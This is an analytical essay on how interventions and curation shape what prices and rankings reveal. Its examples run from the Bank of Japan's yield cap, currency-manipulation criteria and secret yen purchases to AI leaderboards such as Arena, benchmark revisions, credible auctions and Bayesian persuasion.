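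Even forced selling can be informative. It showed that pension funds had borrowed more than they could safely manage, which regulators needed to know. The Bank could learn this without letting the funds collapse, but funds that expect another rescue have less reason to borrow cautiously. Setting a deadline for the purchases helps, as does offering a price low enough that nobody sells to the central bank for convenience.

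### Holding a yield for seven years

The Bank of Japan's policy of yield curve control was much closer to the unlimited offer at 40 cents in the stadium example. On 21 September 2016 the bank announced that it would keep the yield on ten-year government bonds at around zero. The bank wanted to keep borrowing cheap until inflation reached 2%. The policy lasted until 19 March 2024.

For several years this took less buying than the Bank's previous policy. Annual growth in its bond holdings fell from about ¥80 trillion to less than ¥20 trillion by 2019. Traders believed the promise, so few tested it. But a cap that few traders test gives the central bank hardly any information, because neither the yield nor the quantity it has to buy moves much.

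Traders did test it in 2022, when interest rates rose around the world. From April, the Bank offered every business day to buy any quantity of ten-year bonds at a yield of 0.25%. It bought about ¥16 trillion of government bonds in June 2022 and more than ¥23 trillion in January 2023, and came to own about half of the market. The size of these purchases, instead of the yield, now reflected what traders thought about Japanese interest rates.

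It also showed up in prices the cap didn't cover. By late 2022, eight- and nine-year bonds yielded more than ten-year bonds, although lenders usually want a higher yield for lending longer. Traders bet that ten-year rates would rise well above the cap, using interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. The swaps were a better guide to future Japanese interest rates than the capped ten-year yield, just as the second Berlin election market was a better guide than the one the FDP's supporters had flooded.

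The bond market worked badly. In October 2022, the newest ten-year bond went four business days without a trade between dealers. The Bank of Japan regularly asks bond dealers and investors how well the market is functioning, and subtracts the percentage who answer "low" from the percentage who answer "high". In February 2023 the result was −64, the worst since the survey began in 2015.

On 20 December 2022 the Bank unexpectedly raised the cap to 0.5%. It said that the bond market was functioning less well and that yields on different bonds were oddly related. It worried that these distortions would spread to companies' borrowing costs, which depend on government bond yields. The ten-year yield jumped to about 0.4% that day, and the price of a ten-year bond fell by roughly 1.5%.

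Traders could profit from that fall without learning anything about the Japanese economy. A trader who had bet against ten-year bonds when their yield was at the cap stood to lose little if the Bank kept the cap and to gain a lot if it didn't. The valuable skill was predicting the Bank's next announcement, which is consistent with Brunnermeier and colleagues' model. The change to 0.5% didn't end this, because traders could start guessing when the Bank would abandon the new cap.

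The cap did not cause all of the damage. The Bank had bought huge quantities of bonds before 2016, and a central bank that owns half the market leaves fewer bonds to trade under any policy. Higher global interest rates were also making bond markets elsewhere more volatile. But the gap between the nine- and ten-year yields is hard to explain without a cap at ten years.

The Bank of Japan could reasonably say that all this was worth it. It published its target, deceived nobody about it, and wanted cheap borrowing more than it wanted an informative bond market. The policy also made it cheaper for a heavily indebted government to borrow, and an outsider looking at the yield can't separate that effect from the official aim. But nobody could reasonably cite the low ten-year yield as proof that investors were relaxed about Japan's debts.

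### When does buying currency count as manipulation?

International law applies the word "manipulation" to governments only in the area of exchange rates. A country that sells its own currency and buys dollars makes its currency cheaper, which helps its exporters and hurts their foreign competitors. Under Article IV of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, members must avoid manipulating exchange rates either to prevent "effective balance of payments adjustment" or to gain an unfair competitive advantage.

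This test depends on intent and is hard to meet. Under the IMF's guidance, a country breaks the rule only if its policy aims at the exchange rate and affects it, and the country is deliberately keeping its currency undervalued to increase its net exports. The IMF must give the country the benefit of any reasonable doubt about its purpose. It has never formally found that a member broke the rule.

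The US Treasury uses numbers. Under a 2015 law, it looks closely at any major trading partner that meets all of these criteria:

- a trade surplus with the United States of at least $15 billion a year
- an overall surplus on its current account, which covers trade and income from abroad, of at least 3% of GDP, or one well above what the Treasury's model would predict
- net purchases of foreign currency in at least eight of 12 months, worth at least 2% of GDP in total.

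The last of these is meant to detect steering from the pattern of trades. A country that only wants to smooth out swings should buy foreign currency in some months and sell it in others. One that buys in nearly every month probably wants to move the exchange rate in one direction. But a government that knows the thresholds can stay under them. If its country's GDP were $500 billion, it could buy $2 billion a month for seven months without meeting the test, while buying $1.3 billion a month for eight months would meet it. It could also get a state-owned bank to do the buying.

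The criterion also counts only purchases of foreign currency, not sales, so a country can spend as much as it likes on making its own currency more expensive without meeting it. This suits US exporters, but for someone who wants to read the exchange rate as a forecast, pushing it up is as bad as pushing it down.

From September 2011 to January 2015, Switzerland's central bank promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 Swiss francs, and in 2012 it bought 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currency to keep that promise. When it ended the policy, the euro fell to about one franc within a day. Years of pressure on the franc had been visible in the central bank's purchases but hardly at all in the exchange rate. *The Informational Content of Asset Prices and Emerging Market Crises* (Aguiar, 1999) had similarly found, in theory, that a managed exchange rate reveals less about long-run economic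 conditions than a floating one.

The Swiss central bank kept buying foreign currency after 2015, and in December 2020 the US Treasury labelled Switzerland a currency manipulator. The bank replied that it was trying to prevent falling prices at home, not help exporters, but both aims call for the same trades. In April 2021, under a new administration, the Treasury found that Switzerland, Taiwan and Vietnam met all three of its criteria, but said there wasn't enough evidence of an improper purpose to call any of them a manipulator.

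The manipulator label can also be a bargaining tool. The Treasury applied it to China in August 2019 under an older and vaguer law, although China had met only one of the three criteria in the previous report. It withdrew the label in January 2020, two days before the United States and China signed a trade deal. In its January 2026 report, the Treasury named no manipulators but kept ten economies, including China, Japan and Switzerland, on its monitoring list.

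### Secret intervention

Governments often buy or sell currency without announcing it. In Japan, the finance ministry makes the decision and the central bank carries it out. On 22 September 2022 the ministry spent ¥2.8 trillion supporting the yen and immediately confirmed it. On 21 October it spent another ¥5.6 trillion but refused to comment. The yen strengthened from nearly 152 to the dollar to about 146 within hours.

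The best argument for secrecy is that an announced plan helps speculators. If the ministry says it will defend the yen at 150, traders can bet against the yen there, knowing they will lose little if the defence succeeds and gain a lot if it fails. The Bank of Japan's yield cap offered the same one-sided bet. If traders don't know when the ministry will act or how much it will spend, betting against the yen is riskier at any level. Secrecy also lets a government try an intervention without losing face if it fails.

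One reason to announce an intervention is that even a large one is small compared with the currency market, where trillions of dollars change hands every day. An intervention may work mainly by showing traders what the government will do next, which a secret purchase can't do. When interventions are secret, rumours may also lead traders to mistake an ordinary large order for the government's.

Secret purchases can also work through deception. Traders who see someone buying a huge quantity of yen may think the buyer knows something about Japan's economy or interest rates, and buy yen themselves. The government then gets a bigger effect for its money because traders have misunderstood whose order it was. On Noggle's view, this would be manipulation if the ministry was relying on their mistake, but not if it only wanted them to be unsure when it would intervene again.

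A government can be open about some things and not others. In Bond and Goldstein's 2011 model, a government with a moderate rescue policy should publish its goal, because this removes a risk that discourages informed people from trading. Publishing what it knows about the company discourages them, because they lose the benefit of help that the price doesn't already reflect. Siemroth, using a different model, finds that a policy-maker whose decisions have a large effect on the asset should usually publish what she knows before trading starts. For currencies, the argument for publishing the goal suggests that a ministry could say what it is trying to prevent, such as sudden falls, without disclosing when it will trade.

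Japan also publishes its trades after a delay. On 31 October 2022 the ministry reported that it had spent ¥6.3 trillion over the previous month, and in February 2023 it published the amount for each day. The daily figures confirmed a second secret intervention, of ¥0.7 trillion on 24 October. Economists could then study the effects of the purchases, but the figures came more than three months too late for anyone who had bought yen that day because they thought another private investor knew something.

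## When does curating a leaderboard change who wins?

An AI leaderboard has no ranking until its operator chooses the models, the questions and the formula, whereas a currency would have a price even if its government didn't trade it. Some of the operator's choices favour particular companies, and we can often work out by how much.

Arena is the best-known leaderboard that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, then became a company called LMArena and later took its present name. Visitors vote on thousands of pairs of answers from unnamed models, and Arena calls each pair a battle.

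### How votes become ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each AI model *i* has a strength *π*ᵢ, and its chance of beating model *j* is *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). Arena converts strengths into ratings *R* on a scale like the one used in chess:

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

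A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, and a model rated 10 points above is expected to win 51.4%. The ratings are the ones that make the actual votes most likely. At those ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Two models can get comparable ratings without facing each other. If A wins 64% of its battles with B, and B wins 64% of its battles with C, then A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. This assumes that strength is a single quantity and that visitors keep asking the same kinds of questions.

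The operator still decides which models enter, how often each one appears, when to retire it, and whether to correct for factors such as answer length. In April 2025, critics objected to how Arena had handled entry, appearances and retirement.

### Private tests before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. They had a stake in the result, but they also had access to data that most outsiders lacked.

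Their most damaging finding concerned models that companies test on Arena under false names before release. The researchers collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 for Meta if a separate leaderboard for images is included. They found none from academic labs. The models' answers can be wrong, so the counts are approximate.

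A company that tests 27 variants can publish the one with the best score and withdraw the others. Singh and colleagues said that allowing this was an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as its system could handle. It said big labs submitted more variants because they built more models, and that since the start of 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

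That is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but a weaker one to the charge of unequal treatment, because companies could not benefit from testing several variants at once if they didn't know it was allowed. Singh and colleagues say they learned of this option only by talking to the organisers, and LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that it was open to everyone. Private testing was also a large part of LMArena's work. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models.

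### How much does the best of 27 gain?

Suppose a company submits several equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. A rating reaches that precision after roughly 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, because the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. By chance, the highest-rated variant will score above its true rating by an average of 6 points if the company submits two variants, 15 if it submits ten, and about 20 if it submits 27.

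Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. LMArena objected, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise. But a company that may publish only the higher score can use that noise to gain rank, and when competitors are this close together, 20 points moves a model about five places.

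The two sides disagreed much more about the total gain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, reporting in one place that ten variants would add about 100 points and in another that 20 variants would add about 50. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. This is a good objection because the gain is proportional to the spread. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires 27.

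LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14, so that estimate is reasonable if the variants are equally good. Variants usually differ in quality, since a company has little reason to test 27 copies of the same model. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

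The next table compares the winning variant with the average one when variants truly differ. The standard error is still 10 points.

| Variants tested | Standard deviation of true quality | Apparent lead of the winner | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 points | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 points | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 points | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 27 | 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
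| 27 | 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

As the variants become more different, the apparent lead grows, but less of it is due to luck. Votes cast after the launch reduce the part due to luck. If a model enters with 1,200 private votes and 20 points of luck, another 2,000 votes reduce the luck to 7.5 points. Discarding the private votes removes it immediately.

New votes don't remove the real part, and LMArena argued that they shouldn't, because a good benchmark helps companies find their best models. That argument would be more convincing if every company could test the same number of variants. In the last row, a rival whose variants are just as good on average, but who can test only one, is still 36 points behind after all the luck is gone.

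The winning variant is also better only at pleasing Arena's visitors. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025. The version Meta released then came 32nd, a drop far too large to be explained by luck. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and tightened its rules.

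Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. A company that wants a public score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Under an earlier version of the policy, LMArena did this only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, so a company could gain 15 points by picking the best of ten without its score being marked. But LMArena had promised to require 2,000 new votes, and the current policy requires only "enough".

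Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger rules that the current policy doesn't include. One would require publishing every private score, and the other would limit each company to testing perhaps three variants at a time. With a limit of three, the expected gain from luck would be about 8 points.

### Who appears, and who disappears

On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's rating, because the Bradley-Terry method compares wins with expected wins. Ten times as many appearances only reduce the rating's standard error to about a third.

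LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, which makes sense for a site that depends on volunteers. But its researchers had earlier proposed favouring the pairs whose results were least certain, and Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the leaderboard did this. Arena now samples public models roughly evenly, with extra appearances for new and leading ones. It reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, although this can't supply the missing data from battles that never happened.

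Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. The retired models included 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 89% of fully open-source ones. These rates differ only modestly, and retiring old models leaves more votes for new ones.

Retirement can still change the order of the models that remain. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on another. If D retires just as visitors switch to the second type, B keeps its early wins and avoids the later losses. A 90% win rate alone would put B 382 points ahead of D, while an equal mix of the two task types would give B 55% of the wins and a 35-point lead. The simulation had four models, and D's retirement changed the ranking.

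The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it did. The share of visitors' questions in languages other than English did rise, from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian would have missed votes from the visitors most likely to favor it. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

### Votes as study material

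A company that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends to it, so appearing often also gives the company more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9% of the questions, not the paper's 8.8%. The two sides were mostly counting different things, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, and the concentration among companies remains either way. Testing more private variants also brings a company more questions. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the experiment, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

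Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them, and about 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from Arena, with another AI model as judge. Against a Llama model of similar size, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

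The paper's abstract describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of "up to 112%". LMArena replied that a fixed test with an AI judge isn't equivalent to Arena, and it's right that nobody has shown a gain of that size in human votes. ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena's visitors do, but that agreement might not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. The flat MMLU scores are more informative, because they suggest that the training taught the model little beyond what Arena's visitors ask and like.

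Arena still shares conversations with companies when it tests their unreleased models. This helps companies learn what people want from AI, but it also gives those that test the most the most material for preparing their models for the leaderboard.

### Correcting for style

Some adjustments to the votes may make the ranking better. Visitors tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so a company can gain votes by making its model wordier. In August 2024 three of Arena's researchers, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, introduced a correction called style control in the post *Does Style Matter?*. They added a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

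log-odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + *γ* × (difference in style)

Here strengths are on a logarithmic scale, and style means an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type. Each feature has its own *γ*, estimated from the votes at the same time as the strengths. For length, *γ* was about 0.25 per standard deviation, and for each of the others it was about 0.03 or less. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes. That advantage is worth 43 rating points, more than twice the gain from luck in picking the best of 27.

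Arena's style control correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini down the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model up. In April 2025 it moved Meta's experimental Llama 4 from second place to fifth. Arena later made style control the default but let visitors switch it off.

Style control applies the same rule to every model, so it passes the test of swapping the names. The objection is that style and substance overlap. If one answer is longer because it covers part of the question that the other ignored, style control removes credit that the longer answer earned. Votes alone can't separate padding from useful detail, but an experiment could if people voted on the same answers rewritten at several lengths.

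The operator also decides what counts as style. Flattery and a chatty tone are harder to measure than length and headings, and leaving them out of the correction helps whichever company is best at them. An operator that tried several definitions and kept the one whose ranking it liked best would be doing the same thing as a company that tests 27 variants and keeps the one with the best score. Showing the ranking with and without the correction limits the damage, because readers can see which models' positions depend on it.

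### Withholding small gains

Another adjustment deliberately makes each published score less exact. It is used for contests in which people repeatedly submit answers to a hidden test and see a score each time. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that a competitor can climb the leaderboard in such a contest without learning anything about the subject.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a competitor submits random answers 700 times. The scores average 50%, each with a standard error of 0.8 points. She keeps the roughly 350 submissions that scored above 50% and, for each question, chooses the answer that most of them gave. Her new score is about 59%. On new questions, she would score 50% again.

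Under Blum and Hardt's method, the operator shows a competitor a new, rounded score only if it beats her previous best by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise she sees her old score again. If her best is 50% and the margin is 3 points, 700 random submissions have about a 5% chance of producing even one new score, so she learns almost nothing about which submissions to combine.

Blum and Hardt proved that with *n* questions and *k* submissions, the error in the best displayed score is at most a constant times (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), with high probability. In this example, going from 700 submissions to 7,000 raises that limit by only about 5%.

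A leaderboard that records only improvements above a set margin can hide a real improvement of 1 point. An operator could also choose the margin to protect a leader whose rival is 2 points behind. Blum and Hardt offered a version that removes this choice by calculating the margin from how much the new submission's answers differ from those of the previous best.

The random-answer trick wouldn't work on Arena, where visitors keep bringing new questions. But Arena could apply the same idea to private tests by telling companies only whether a new variant had clearly beaten their last one. Companies would then learn less from noise and could still find big improvements.

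### Replacing the questions

Leaderboards that use a fixed set of questions eventually need new ones, because models reach the top scores or are trained on the answers. Whoever picks the new questions can affect the ranking.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. It launched with 3,000 questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), and Epoch AI describes a later version with 2,500. The same organisations have now produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

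The even split between reasoning and knowledge questions affects the overall scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran HLE-Diamond, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude scored 58% on knowledge and GPT scored 50%. Claude therefore leads by 68% to 64% overall. Its lead would shrink to 2 points if three-quarters of the questions tested reasoning, and neither mix is obviously right.

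Old scores on the full exam don't carry over to HLE-Diamond. If an operator kept the models' answers, it could rescore those given to unchanged questions in the new selection, which would show how much of any change in scores came from the choice of questions.

SWE-bench Verified is a more awkward case because OpenAI, an AI developer, both created the benchmark and abandoned it. In the original SWE-bench, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and released 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

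Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons to stop using the benchmark. First, engineers had examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. Second, the benchmark was contaminated, as all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

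The 59.4% applies to only part of the test and comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If those were impossible, no model could score above 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible, in some cases apparently because it had learned the software's later history in training. Those 31 tasks are worth 6 percentage points, far more than the gap between the leading models.

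OpenAI had a competitive interest in this decision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, another company's test, on which it had announced a record for GPT-5.2. The audit was also one-sided. It examined tasks that o3 tended to fail, but not tasks where a bad fix might have passed.

OpenAI's next actions make a self-serving motive less likely. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, in which OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. This time OpenAI also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones.

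In both cases OpenAI gave up on the test instead of deleting the bad tasks and recalculating the scores. Deleting them would have fixed the flawed marking but not the contamination. It would also have let OpenAI, a competitor, choose which of its rivals' successes no longer counted.

### Changing the recipe of an index

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one number, the Intelligence Index, and has revised it repeatedly in 2026. In August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points. After version 5 of the index appeared on October 27, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The top score fell because the tests were harder, and Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

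Version 5 is a weighted average of nine tests. It dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three others. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the total, which makes it harder for companies to train on the tests.

GPT-6 Astra came second to Claude with 57, close enough that the choice of weights could decide the order. Claude beat GPT by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode, a programming test, but lost by 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks. Each test counts for 15% of the total. Moving FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would add 2.0 points to Claude's total and 3.2 to GPT's, which would probably reverse the order. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, which is a reasonable principle, but others are just as reasonable.

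Open-weight models lost the most ground. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leader by 12 points, compared with a gap of 3 in the previous version. (Moonshot hadn't yet released the model's weights.) Perhaps some models did worse on the private tests because they had trained on public ones. But harder questions also widen the gaps between models. The physics test CritPt now uses 40 of its 70 questions, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved every time. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 and Kimi 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could solve the other 30, they would score 84% and 69% on the full test, a gap of 15.

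Leaving out easy questions is sensible, because a test that every model passes doesn't separate the leaders. But it means the jump from 3 points to 12 doesn't show that open-weight models fell behind in October.

AI developers also supply the judges. The Artificial Analysis methodology uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the Index. Using three companies' models reduces any one company's advantage, but not the effect of preferences that all three share and a Chinese model lacks. A bias of 100 rating points on this test would change the Index by 0.75 points. That couldn't explain Kimi's 12-point deficit, but it is most of the gap between first and second place.

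### When the ranked companies pay

Arena now earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this business was bringing in $100 million a year. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), the figure was $30 million in January, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that investment. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI.

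This doesn't show that customers rank higher. The votes come from visitors who don't know which model they are judging, so Arena has fewer ways to favour customers than the credit rating agencies that adjusted their models' results for paying banks. It could still favour them when deciding how many private variants its system has capacity for, when to retire a model, and when a preliminary score becomes final. To check those decisions for favouritism, an outsider would need to know who pays Arena.

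FrontierMath shows that this can go badly even when nobody proves cheating. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a set of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems, and the best models then solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

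OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, admitted that it should have been more open, and began preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That score alone isn't evidence of cheating, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, probably used less computing power, and faced a slightly different set of problems.

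A company that promises not to train on the problems can still use them in other ways. If it can mark its own answers, it can test many versions of a model and announce the best result, as Meta could on Arena. Keeping the solutions from the sponsor prevents this only if somebody else marks the answers and reports every attempt.

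## Must interventions be announced, and can outsiders check them?

Suppose an auctioneer sells a painting in a second-price auction, where the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. One bidder offers $100 and the other $60, so the price should be $60. The auctioneer tells the winner it is $99. She can't object, because for all she knows somebody did bid $99. The other bidder doesn't notice anything wrong either, because his $60 bid would also have lost in an honest auction.

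Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation safe if the auctioneer breaks the rules but what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if no safe deviation pays the auctioneer better than following the rules.

The two bidders could expose the $99 by comparing their bids, but people in this position rarely do. Akbarpour and Li quote an industry newsletter on online advertising auctions, where some auctioneers raised the minimum price after seeing the bids. The practice persisted because neither buyers nor publishers had all the data. Publishing the final price doesn't solve the problem, since with three or more bidders each loser can suppose that another loser bid $99. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him, caught him.

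A different auction design can remove the temptation to cheat. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer can't misstate it. In an ascending auction, a seller who invents a bid of $99 risks the real bidder dropping out. But first-price bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid, and ascending auctions take longer. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025), a seller with private costs can cheat safely even in a first-price auction, though simple public announcements restore credibility. The seller might also offer one bidder a secret side deal that benefits both, much as an exchange might with a favoured trading firm.

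### Replaying the record

An operator can let outsiders repeat its calculations. Suppose a market uses the LMSR with *b* = 100, opens at 50%, and publishes every trade:

| Log entry | Payment | Price of YES afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Market opens | | 50.0% |
| Ann buys 50 YES | $28.09 | 62.2% |
| Ben buys 30 NO | $12.41 | 55.0% |

Anyone with the formula and the log can reproduce these figures. If the operator displayed 60% at the end, charged Ann $30 or quietly changed *b*, their results wouldn't match the operator's. If the operator left Ben's trade out of the log, Ben could notice.

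But the operator could add a trade that never happened. A made-up purchase of 40 YES would raise the price to 64.6%, and the arithmetic would still work. Ann and Ben would assume that a stranger had bought, and the operator would only owe money to itself. It would lose money only if real traders then bought NO at the reduced price. Auction houses do something similar when they call out fake "chandelier" bids, which Akbarpour and Li say Christie's and Sotheby's may do legally. A replay checks only the operator's arithmetic, so somebody also has to check that the traders exist and don't work for the operator.

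Leaderboards are harder to replay. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* claims that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" because the company open-sources its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data. Outsiders can check how the code turns the released votes into ratings, but not how Arena chose which models to show. Arena promises sampling that is "typically uniform, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", and almost any sampling rate would fit that description.

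A company whose model rarely appears is therefore in the same position as the bidder who paid $99. Cohere, for example, could see only its own battles. To compare companies, Singh and colleagues had to combine public records, battles they had collected themselves, and 43,000 battles that LMArena had shared with Cohere.

Arena could let outsiders replay its sampling without announcing each pairing beforehand. It could publish the sampling probabilities, draw the pairs with a random-number program, and release the program's starting number a month later. To prove that it hadn't picked a convenient starting number afterwards, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the number before drawing any pairs. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the number. It doesn't reveal the number, but it would no longer match if Arena changed the number.

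### An honest test can still persuade

An operator can announce its rule, follow it exactly and publish every result, and still get the answer it wants, because it chose the rule.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, and must report the full outcome truthfully.

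The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a test that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the test incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

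She knows exactly how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it. Her verdicts are the best she can reach from its results, but they are no more accurate than acquitting everyone, which would have been right for 70 defendants. With the test, she is still right about 70, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits.

A forecasting platform could do the same to a news site. Suppose councils approve 30 of every 100 stadium proposals, and the platform knows in advance which ones. It announces that it will publish only two forecasts, 0% and 50%, and gives 50% to all 30 proposals that will be approved and to 30 that won't. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the news site writes "stadium may well go ahead" whenever the forecast reaches 50%, the platform gets 60 such headlines instead of the 30 it would get by publishing what it knows.

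A more demanding audience is harder to exploit. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% certain of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants. The judge could also ask for a different test, unless she must rely on one prosecutor's investigation. Readers of a leaderboard can do something similar by comparing several leaderboards that use different questions.

The example assumes that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), an expert publicly commits to a first experiment and reports its result, but may then run others and reveal only the results that suit him. If the audience doesn't know whether he can do this, he is sometimes less persuasive than an expert who could commit to running only the first experiment. Even an operator that cares only about persuading people may therefore gain from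 making it impossible to hide results.

Publishing totals isn't enough to prevent tampering. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) describes a dealer with 100 cars, 30 of them good. She promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, but buyers see only that 60 cars passed and 40 failed. She would rather keep the good cars, and she can secretly fail them and pass 60 bad ones without changing the totals. Buyers who foresee this won't buy any car.

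A school grading its students might keep the same promise. If it gains more from placing a good student in a job than a weak one, swapping their grades would only hurt it. Totals are therefore enough when the operator has nothing to gain from a swap. But if some of the companies with models on a leaderboard were also its customers, a report of 60 retired models and 40 retained ones wouldn't reassure anyone unless it named them.

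### When an operator should keep secrets

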